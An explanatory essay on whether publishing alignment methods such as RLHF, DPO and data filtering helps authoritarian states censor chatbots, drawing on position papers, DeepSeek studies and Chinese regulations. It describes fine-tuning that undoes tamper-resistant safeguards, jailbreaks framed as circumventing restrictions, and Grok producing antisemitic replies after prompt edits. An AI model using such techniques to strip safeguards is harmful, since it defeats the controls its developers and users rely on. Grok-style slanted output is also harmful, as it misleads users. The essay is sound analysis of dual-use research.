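# Does publishing alignment research strengthen authoritarian censorship?

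## How alignment methods control what a chatbot says

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. In the first stage, called pre-training, its developer trains it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, from which it learns many facts and styles. The developer then trains it further to answer questions as a chatbot should. Alignment methods are techniques for making a model's behaviour follow rules or preferences that someone has chosen. A company may want its chatbot to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and a government may want it to refuse questions about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers to keep generated content in line with "socialist core values".

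Companies and universities publish papers about many of these methods, and often release code, training data and whole models too. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, warn that this work also gives censors tools. How much this helps censors depends on what the methods do and which obstacles to using them publication removes.

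A developer can influence what a chatbot says by choosing the pre-training text, by training the model further (post-training), and by placing controls around the finished model while it runs. "Weights" are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Ball and Hackemann rate the three approaches roughly as follows.

| | Filtering pre-training data | Post-training | Run-time controls |
|---|---|---|---|
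| Access needed | the pre-training pipeline | the model's weights | the running service |
| Computing power | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Skill | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

These are judgements and not measurements, but published experiments put firmer numbers on some of them.

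### Filtering the pre-training data

A model will have trouble repeating a fact that was not in its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this to build models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used an existing language model to list keywords from 24,453 biology documents, then searched every training document for those keywords with a simple program. About 92% of the documents passed this search. In one variant, the team discarded the rest. In another, for part of the training, they sent the rest to a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories), which let the harmless biology back in. They had trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents.

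Filtering the text took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, under 1% of the computing used for training. But the developer must then train a model from scratch on the remaining text. The models in this case had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), yet they could not compete with other open models of their size. Anyone who later wants to remove another topic this way has to start again.

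Filtering a model's training data is hard to undo. Researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. However, they could still give the answer when the prompt included a passage containing it. A chatbot with a search tool could therefore discuss an event that its developer had filtered out of the training data, unless the developer also controlled the search results.

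O'Brien and colleagues note that the same procedure would work for other subjects, and a censor could replace the list of pathogens with a list of names and dates. When other groups filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but does little against general tendencies. If that is right, a censor could filter out a death toll or a dissident's name far more easily than a readiness to criticise the government. They did not test political material, though, and a famous massacre probably appears in more kinds of document than virology does, which could make it harder to filter out.

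They also tried to teach the models falsehoods by having a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixing the results into the training text. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on real biology. The team guesses that the thousands of fabrications were too unconnected to form a coherent false belief, which suggests that instilling a false history at this stage of training would be somewhat difficult.

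### Post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or select good answers to sample prompts and the developer trains an existing model to reproduce them. Writing good answers is slow, and comparing two is often easier, so most developers then train the model on such comparisons.

The classic method for controlling what a chatbot says is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used it. Paid workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. They picked the better response when the goal was helpfulness, but when the goal was harmlessness they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, so that the other could be treated as preferred. The team then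 trained a second model, the reward model, to score responses by predicting these preferences, and adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored highly. Bai and colleagues did not define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let the workers interpret the words as they saw fit, because they wanted to test the training technique and not a particular set of values. A different employer could give workers different instructions and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

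RLHF is cumbersome, because several large models have to sit in memory at once. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs one extra model merely to estimate how good an answer to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that model. The chatbot produces a group of answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes how far that reward stands above or below the rest of the group:

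$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the chatbot gives four answers to a question, one of them a refusal, and the developer rewards refusal with 1 and everything else with 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the refusal gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each other answer about −0.6. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those that did well and less likely to give answers like the others.

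DeepSeek's account of its own chatbot model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), indicates the scale of this training. For safety, the company trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to guidelines fixed beforehand. For helpfulness, it used 66,000 preference pairs. Another DeepSeek model compared the answers in each pair four times, in random order to cancel any bias towards whichever came first. DeepSeek used general instructions and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer training against reward models risked teaching the model to exploit their flaws. The guidelines matter most to a censor, because adding a line to the definition of "unsafe" would change the labels and, through them, the model, with no change to the algorithm.

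Some methods rely even more on written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and comparisons based on those principles replace human ones in the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason over a written policy before it answers. Ball and Hackemann observe that a developer can revise such a text more easily than it can collect new human preferences and retrain a reward model.

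All of this requires the model's weights and people who know how to train it, though not necessarily much hardware. O'Brien and colleagues ran each of their retraining attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter model in about 17 hours on two chips. The effect persists in every copy of the model because it is stored in the weights, but further training can remove it fairly easily. They report that a few hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo the safeguards that earlier researchers had tried to make tamper-resistant.

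### The DPO loss and two preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the simplest of the common methods to write down, and it shows most clearly what an alignment method does and does not contain. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the goal of RLHF, which is to raise the reward $r(x,y)$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ without letting the model drift too far from where it started. They showed that for the model that achieves this best, written $\pi^*$, the reward must equal

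$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the price of drifting, and $Z(x)$ is a quantity that depends only on the prompt and is very hard to compute. A standard model of human choice, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that people prefer one answer to another depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains needs no reward model, and the developer can train the chatbot directly by minimising this loss, a number that measures how badly the model currently fits the preferences:

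$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l)\big)\big]$$

in which $h(y)$ records how much likelier, or less likely, training has made the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset. Each entry holds a prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over entries.
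- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, which the training changes.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the starting model.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The log of the ratio is zero where nothing has changed, positive where the answer has become likelier and negative where it has become less likely.
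- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer picks. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ that the model's current weights imply.
- The minus sign turns a high probability into a low loss.

Now take two entries for the dataset:

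| | Safety pair | Censorship pair |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | a request for instructions for making a bomb | a question about what happened at Tiananmen in 1989 |
| $y_w$ | "I can't help with that." | "I can't help with that." |
| $y_l$ | working instructions | "Soldiers sent to clear the protests shot and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more." |

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every ratio is 1, every log is 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ for both pairs. Suppose after some training each refusal has become about 7.4 times as likely as before (log ratio 2) and each rejected answer about a twentieth as likely (log ratio −3). With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried, the bracket equals $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$, its logistic value is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47, again for both pairs. The calculation uses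 four probabilities and a constant, and has no term for whether an answer is true, dangerous or illegal. One program can train on both pairs in the same run. Swapping $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the right-hand column makes the program teach the model to answer the Tiananmen question.

Safety training does not necessarily make censorship possible without extra work. The arithmetic is the same for each pair, but it doesn't show how a model will generalise. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model will also refuse a reworded question about 1989, or start refusing innocent questions about Beijing. A censor who downloads a dataset full of pairs like the one on the left would still have to produce pairs like the one on the right.

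### Controls at run time

A developer can also control what a chatbot says without changing its weights, by editing its system prompt. Most chatbots receive this hidden block of instructions before the user's words in every conversation, and it may tell the model what role to play and which subjects to avoid. Editing it costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately, and whoever operates the service can do it without knowing how to train a model. But the results can be imprecise. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently moved its answers towards his politics, and that some updates, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led to antisemitic replies.

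Classifiers are the other common control. One may check the user's question and block it before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer and replace it with a refusal. Building a classifier takes some data and machine-learning skill, though pre-trained ones have reduced how much is needed, and running one adds moderate cost. A better classifier is as useful to a censor as to a safety team, because it blocks more of what its owner wants blocked and less of everything else.

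A provider's system prompt and classifiers don't change the model's weights, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without either. Outsiders can use this to tell where a restriction sits. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 gave censored answers about Chinese politics even when they ran it locally, so at least part of that censorship must be in the weights.

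### Refusals, slanted answers and ordinary safety rules

Political censorship of a model means making it refuse, evade or falsify answers on political subjects because a state requires it. A refusal is easy to see, but a reader who does not already know the facts may trust a slanted answer, which omits or distorts facts in favour of an official position.

R1 refused some questions and gave stock official answers to others. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it replied that it could not answer. When asked for the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it returned a paragraph declaring Taiwan an inalienable part of China and said nothing about the movement's history. In both cases it skipped the reasoning it normally writes out before answering. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that drew one of these two responses,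 and 97.3% of them drew the stock official answer, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

Slanted answers take a censor more work to write than refusals, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. One stock refusal can serve as $y_w$ for every forbidden question, whereas a slanted answer has to fit its subject. But the slanted answers in this collection were close to templates, and a censor needs to write a template for Taiwan only once. An answer that engages with the question and misleads on a single point would take more work and would be harder for an outsider to detect.

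Separating political censorship from the safety refusals that most developers share requires comparing models. Naseh and colleagues call the shared refusals "global" censorship (weapons instructions, sexual material involving children, help with cyberattacks) and those peculiar to one model "local" censorship. They discarded every prompt that any of three reference models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, flagged as harmful, and from the rest kept those that R1 censored. Without this filtering, safety refusals could have been counted as political censorship. One of the OpenAI models also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, because many asked for something harmful under a political heading.

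The test's result depends on which reference models are used. If those models adopted the same political refusals, the refusals would count as global and drop out of the data. Comparing outputs also cannot show why a model differs from the others, since a company's own politics could produce the same pattern as a government's orders. Establishing that a state required the behaviour takes evidence from laws, regulators' documents or people who worked on the model.

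### What "publishing" can mean

People who argue about publishing alignment research often have different things in mind, and these save a copyist very different amounts of work.

| What the researchers release | What a copyist no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Paper: the idea, the equations, the settings that worked | invent the method and explore the dead ends |
| Code: the programs behind the experiments | write and debug an implementation |
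| Preference dataset: prompts with preferred and rejected answers | pay people to compare answers, so far as the preferences coincide |
| Training library: maintained software for many methods | build and maintain the machinery for each new project |
| Evaluation set: test questions and a way to score them | work out how to tell whether the training succeeded |
| Open weights: the finished model | pre-train a model, usually the largest expense |

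The DPO paper itself saved effort by building on published work. Rafailov and colleagues, a university team, used 170,000 dialogues with preference labels that Anthropic had released. They applied their method to openly available models, including one that others had fine-tuned with a public training library called TRLX. Their contribution was mostly an equation that removes the need for a reward model and reinforcement learning, which makes training much simpler to implement, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Quality did not suffer on the original tests. In summarising forum posts, the DPO model beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time and the PPO model 57%, with GPT-4 as judge. A paper like this saves effort for everyone who later uses its method, whatever they want a model to say.

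A preference dataset is more closely tied to its purpose. Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness data at once, promised to release the harmlessness data later, and hoped that such releases would become standard practice. A censor could use these datasets to make a pleasant, capable assistant, but would still need political examples. Data made by experts can be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the public collection of biology texts and test questions that gave them the keywords for their filter, the material for their attacks and the questions for scoring the result. Political refusals presumably require less scarce expertise than virology. An evaluation set could still save a censor some work. Naseh and colleagues assembled a list of prompts to expose censorship, and a similar list would serve as a checklist for a developer who must censor.

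Researchers can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, models and training data, but withheld the documents that the filter had removed. This is a modest precaution, because anyone who runs the filter over the same public web text should find much the same documents.

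## The argument that publication helps censors, and the replies

Researchers who publish alignment methods have known for years that censors might use them. In their 2022 paper on Anthropic's RLHF work, Bai and colleagues called it a "very legitimate concern" that people could use such techniques for censorship, fraud and misinformation. They were worried because the techniques worked so well. In the crudest case, they wrote, anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. This had already happened by accident, when a bug reversed the sign while researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model still wrote natural English, but the training pushed it towards negative sentiment.

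Simply reversing harmlessness training would not suit a censor, though, because the resulting chatbot would help people plan bank robberies, which no government wants. In the same paper, Bai and colleagues also remark that by changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in training, they could get models that were "extremely avoidant" on sensitive topics, or models that almost always engaged with them. This is closer to what a censor needs, which is avoidance on some subjects and engagement on the rest.

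Despite the warning, they wanted researchers to publish more. They agreed that language models could do harm, but thought that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". They suspected that some groups kept preference data secret for commercial reasons, and suggested that an independent body with legal, ethical and cultural expertise might build a high-quality dataset for everyone. If each organisation kept its knowledge to itself, they argued, it would be almost impossible to build the community of experts needed to deal with safety failures. These views are hard to reconcile with the warning about censorship, because if the technique can help a censor, data that teaches a model to decline politely can presumably help a little too.

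Mona Wang, who studies digital surveillance and censorship, and Kerem Göksel, a language-model engineer, went much further in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, an essay for the newsletter Reboot. They wrote it early in Donald Trump's second presidency, when DeepSeek's refusals to answer political questions were recent news. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states and corporations. They add that censorship is not always objectionable, but that "safety measures", "content policy" and "silencing dissent" can all refer to the same mechanisms. In one of their examples, from the months before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI added an instruction to ChatGPT's system prompt to refuse general requests about voting procedures.

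Their claim that "all AI alignment is censorship" is too broad even by their own definition. Much of post-training, such as training a model to summarise a document well, doesn't suppress any particular content. But their narrower point, that the mechanism is the same whatever people call it, is consistent with the DPO calculation above, in which the safety pair and the censorship pair had identical losses.

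Wang and Göksel complain that alignment researchers worry about models or users becoming too powerful but rarely about the companies and states that control the models, partly because those companies and states fund much of the research. They also expect the restrictions to accumulate, since developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. They propose greater openness through funding for research that measures and circumvents censorship, standard transparency reports, a way to appeal against what a company censors, and models whose makers disclose the training data and the alignment process.

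### Ball and Hackemann's position paper

The fullest academic statement of the concern comes from Sarah Ball, a doctoral researcher at LMU Munich, and Phil Hackemann, a political scientist. Their paper won the Outstanding Position Paper Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026). A position paper argues for a view and need not report new experiments. Hackemann summarized the paper's message for LMU's news service in *The other side of AI safety* (2026), saying that the tools that make AI safe can also make it a censor.

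On the web page for the paper, Ball and Hackemann distinguish deliberate misuse of alignment methods from the usual worry that an AI system might pursue the wrong goals by accident. Their first main claim is that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic", because a definition such as making AI follow "human intentions and values" leaves open whose intentions and values. Their second is that powerful people already misuse the methods, and they offer as examples China's testing rules for chatbots and Elon Musk's changes to Grok. Their third is that the problem is becoming more urgent. In a survey of six countries, 34% of respondents used generative AI weekly in 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, supply the leading models, and by one measure the average level of liberal democracy in the world has fallen to its 1985 level.

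A country with a large market can influence which rules companies apply abroad. Ball and Hackemann point out that a company that wants Chinese customers must obey Chinese censorship law, and may find it cheaper to apply the strictest rules to everyone than to train a separate version of its model for each country.

All alignment suppresses or changes some output, so they need a way to tell misuse from use. They count an application as misuse if it meets either of two conditions:

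- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decisions nor contest them.

They accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and offer these two conditions, neither of which mentions technique, to identify cases that should count as misuse even under the strictest definition. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb meets neither condition, but refusing on a government's orders to say what happened at Tiananmen meets the one about human rights. The condition about private interests is much looser. Users see almost nothing of how companies train chatbots, so many ordinary commercial decisions could count as misuse if they also left users worse off.

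Ball and Hackemann recommend that companies disclose their alignment policies, methods and datasets, at least to independent auditors. Disclosure rules don't help where the state is the censor, so they also want standard tests that can detect suppression without the developer's cooperation and that cover far more countries and topics than existing ones. They want competition among developers, so that users who learn that a chatbot is misleading can switch to another. They also call for public education, and for researchers to write honestly about how others could misuse their work. Many conferences already require a statement on this, but an analysis of statements from the 2020 NeurIPS conference found that most were superficial, and ICML's instructions supply a stock sentence that authors may use instead of a discussion. Competition and education would probably do more for users in open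 societies than for people in China, where Western chatbots are unavailable.

They do not want alignment research to stop. They cite reports of people driven to suicide where a chatbot's alignment was missing or faulty, and warn that an unrestricted model could help criminals and terrorists and that badly aligned systems could do more damage as they come to act with less human supervision. These harms are also their answer to the libertarian view that alignment research should end. Libertarians might say that adults can decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every Word document for dangerous content. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) help safeguard freedom, much as virtual private networks let people get round internet censorship.

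Ball and Hackemann also consider the opposite view, that the danger is exaggerated. One argument for this view is that laws and courts prevent abuse, at least in democracies. They reply that this takes a strong rule of law and the technical ability to check what companies do, that many countries have no such laws, and that the US constitution might even protect a company that manipulates its own chatbot. Another argument is that governments can censor AI without alignment methods, for instance by banning a chatbot outright. Ball and Hackemann don't reply to this directly, although it matters a great deal to whether published research makes any difference.

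### The premises of the objection

Anyone who wants to conclude that researchers should publish less needs a longer argument than Ball and Hackemann's. It would run roughly like this:

1. Alignment methods work for any goal, including political censorship.
2. Authoritarian states want to use them for political censorship.
3. Publication lowers what it costs those states, or the companies they regulate, to use the methods.
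4. The lower cost leads to more censorship, or to censorship that works better.
5. The resulting harm is greater than the good that publication does.

Ball and Hackemann argue mainly for the first two. They compare the methods by access, cost and depth to assess what a censor could do with each. They address what governments want with cases from China and reports from Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran of state intervention or attempts to build politically compliant models.

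The paper's abstract comes close to the premise about cost when it says that pursuing a "perfectly aligned" model gives malicious actors an "ever-improving tool".

The evidence that publication helps censors includes no comparison between censors who have the published work and censors who lack it. A Chinese company that trains its chatbot to refuse political questions shows that the methods work for censors, but not that the company would have failed, or spent more, if Anthropic had not published its 2022 paper.

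Ball and Hackemann lean toward the view that publishing alignment research does more good than harm, since they call the research essential. They never ask for limits on publication, and several of their recommendations, such as disclosed datasets and shared tests, would increase it.

### How much a publication saves a censor

The premise about cost depends on a difference, the marginal uplift, which is what a publication adds to a censor's abilities beyond the best alternative the censor already has. Measured as a saving, it is

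$$U = C_{\text{without}} - C_{\text{with}}$$

where $C_{\text{with}}$ is the cost of reaching the censor's goal with the publication and $C_{\text{without}}$ is the cost of reaching it without. A sensible censor without the publication would take the cheapest route left:

$$C_{\text{without}} = \min(C_{\text{reinvent}},\ C_{\text{buy}},\ C_{\text{substitute}})$$

The three costs are those of reinventing the method, buying it or a finished product, and using a cruder substitute. A route counts only if it works well enough for the censor. If $U$ is negative, the censor ignores the publication and the uplift is zero.

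Suppose a government orders a company to keep its chatbot off certain subjects. The company's engineers could adopt a published training method in 1 month, or reinvent it in 6 months if it were unpublished. Nobody will sell them the method, but they could build an adequate keyword filter in 2 months. Publication therefore saves the company 1 month, because without it the engineers would build the filter rather than spend 6 months reinventing the method.

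The result changes a lot if the filter is not good enough:

| The company's situation | Cheapest route without the publication | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is adequate | filter, 2 months | 1 month |
| The filter needs 3 more months of repairs, because users get past it by rewording | repaired filter, 5 months | 4 months |
| No filter would satisfy the government | reinvention, 6 months | 5 months |
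| No filter would do, but a contractor sells the method for the price of 3 months' work | purchase, 3 months | 2 months |

Suppose an outsider assigns probability $p$ to the filter being adequate, with reinvention as the only other route. The expected saving is $1 \times p + 5 \times (1-p) = 5 - 4p$ months, or 3 months at even odds. An estimate of uplift therefore depends heavily on what the government demands, because a filter can block a question about 1989 or return a stock paragraph about Taiwan, but it cannot work an official slant into the answer to a question that nobody foresaw.

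Companies may also share the work of reinventing an unpublished method, and an authoritarian government could order them to do so. Suppose ten companies face the same censorship order and a filter cannot satisfy it. If each takes 6 months to reinvent the method alone, they spend 60 months in total. Publication would cut this to 10, since each would need only 1 month to adopt the method. But if one company reinvents it and shares it with the other nine, the total without publication is only 15 months, so publication saves 5 months instead of 50.

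None of this shows that publication increases censorship. A company that must censor its chatbot before launch will do so whether the work takes 2 months or 6. Finishing sooner saves money but doesn't make the chatbot refuse more requests. Publication adds to censorship where cost was an obstacle, for instance if the government would otherwise have dropped an expensive demand or the company would have settled for a less effective filter. It could even have the opposite effect, because a government with no affordable way to censor chatbots might ban them altogether, and people may learn more from a censored chatbot than from none.

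### When publication helps misuse more than defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a more general way to judge such cases, which also counts how a publication helps people who resist misuse. The paper responded to a dispute over GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI held back the model's larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it.

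Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software flaws is weak. A software company can often write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users automatically over the internet. They contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Misuse of AI often exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are even harder to change.

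How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from other attackers, and on whether they can apply it. The actors who gain most are capable enough to use a published idea but not to come up with it. Who gains most also depends on what is published. A new insight helps strong actors who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps weaker actors, because strong ones can write their own from the paper. A trained model helps those who cannot afford the training.

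DeepSeek could probably have devised many alignment methods itself, or come close, since its researchers devised GRPO. A ministry without engineers could not use these methods even after publication. In between are developers who can fine-tune an open model but would not have invented preference training, and some of the smaller states that want compliant chatbots may depend on such developers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable actors, which here would mean looking only at China. But a smaller state might also be able to adapt a model that someone else has already censored, which would reduce what it gains from the research.

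How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they would have known the findings already, how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. In most computer security, the owner of a program normally wants to repair it. A state-censored chatbot belongs to the censor or to a company under the censor's orders, so the defenders are users, outside auditors and people who modify open models. They can use the same publications, as the reversible DPO pair shows, but their remedy has to reach users one at a time, and the state can block the websites that offer it. Publication therefore looks less useful to defenders inside the country, who need it most, than to those outside it.

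Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a whole strand of research rather than a single paper, because later work often removes the weaknesses that made the first paper seem harmless. The strands of alignment research differ in whom they help. Work that makes models resist jailbreaks helps whoever set the restrictions, so under a censor it makes those restrictions harder for users to get round, whereas published jailbreaks make this easier.

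Proponents of this argument also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. They say a researcher should ask what the whole field ought to do, which makes the marginal uplift to censors much larger. The DPO paper on its own helped censors relatively little, because they could already have used RLHF with PPO, which was public. But if no work on preference training had been published, they would not have had that alternative either.

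Some people in the field work for companies that have to censor. Even if researchers in London and San Francisco all agreed to withhold a method, DeepSeek's researchers would still be free to develop and share it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, that possibility is independent discovery by a potential attacker, so it belongs in the calculation and is not the kind of excuse they reject.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. This would not settle whether to publish, because they deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories.

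### Other means, reinvention and purpose

Governments have other ways to censor a chatbot, and where these are adequate, published alignment research helps them little. A ban, for example, requires no machine learning. But a ban on foreign chatbots doesn't control what domestic ones say, and a ban on all chatbots means giving up a technology that most governments want. Output filters can be conspicuous. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which shows the user which subject is forbidden.

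A system prompt also takes little effort to write, and it can produce slanted answers as well as refusals. However, a model follows a system prompt reliably only because its developer has already trained it to follow instructions. Wang and Göksel observe that post-training is what makes a model's output meaningful and commercially viable. A system prompt can therefore replace one alignment paper but not the whole literature. Without that literature, the censor would lack this easy substitute but would also have no chatbot worth censoring. If the objection is extended to more of the research, publication saves the censor more effort, but more of that effort would have gone into building the chatbot itself.

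The replication of GPT-2 is weak evidence for the reply that censors would invent the methods anyway. After OpenAI held back GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding it was futile. But OpenAI had withheld only the larger models, not the idea behind them. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that far more people can recreate a model from a paper than could have had the original insight. GRPO is better evidence because DeepSeek's researchers invented it, though they did so by removing a part from PPO, a published algorithm. It shows that they can improve on published methods, but not how long they would have taken without any.

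Reinvention also takes time, 6 months in the example, even if it is certain to happen. The reply is strongest for simple ideas. Any competent team would think of fine-tuning a model on written refusals, but the algebra that lets DPO work without a reward model is less obvious, though a censor could manage without DPO.

Others may say that the methods are neutral and only their purpose matters, so the blame belongs to the government that chooses the rules. This is a reasonable view about blame, and it fits Ball and Hackemann's definition of misuse, which depends on rights and interests rather than technique. But it doesn't answer the objection, because the objection starts from the premise that the methods can serve any purpose, and a censor's costs fall by the same amount whoever is to blame.

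Researchers also cannot limit a paper to the use they intended. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, explains that once a conference has published a paper, nobody owns the ideas in it. The authors can insist on a citation, but they cannot stop anyone from using the ideas unless they hold a patent, and few researchers apply for one.

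Sorting research by purpose before publishing it would probably not keep the most useful work from censors. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that alignment often depends on context and preference, while capability control sets hard limits on what a model may do, even when users actively try to get past them. Researchers could use this distinction to publish work on hard limits against weapons and withhold work on shaping opinions. But a government that forbids discussion of 1989 also wants a hard limit that holds against determined users, so it would probably find the work on capability control more useful.

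## What regulations and insider accounts show that censors need

China has written rules that a chatbot must meet before the public may use it. These rules, and what people in the industry have told reporters about following them, show fairly well what tools and labour political censorship of a model requires.

### The 2023 Interim Measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), enacted the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in August 2023. The measures describe forbidden output in broad terms. Ball and Hackemann cite the bans on content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, threatens national unity or harms the nation's image. The last of these could cover a lot of accurate history, so companies have to work out for themselves where the limits are.

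Most generative models also need the CAC's approval before release, according to a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) cites a report that the authorities ordered two services to close in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba released their first approved chatbots the next month, and by 2024 China had 188 approved providers. That many companies could hardly have complied if compliance required techniques known only to a few leading laboratories, although some of them may have built on a model that another company had already censored.

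### Lists, question banks and pass marks

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out how companies can pass the assessment. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it sets the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. A company may assess itself or hire someone else to do it. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal affairs must sign the report.

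The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps nearly all of the numbers, and DeepSeek and other companies helped draft it.

Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest include copyright, privacy and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. China Media Project notes that the list also covers harm to users' physical and mental health. A Chinese company therefore has to prevent many of the same things as an American one, and published safety datasets could presumably help it with those, though not with the political entries.

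| What the company prepares or checks | Minimum size or pass mark |
|---|---|
| Sources of training data | no source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content, checked before and after collection |
| Training data as a whole | 96% clean in a sample of 4,000 items checked by hand, and 98% in a machine-checked sample of a tenth of the data |
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
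| Test questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 questions, updated monthly; 90% of answers clean in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions; 95% refused in a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions; no more than 5% refused in a sample of 300 |

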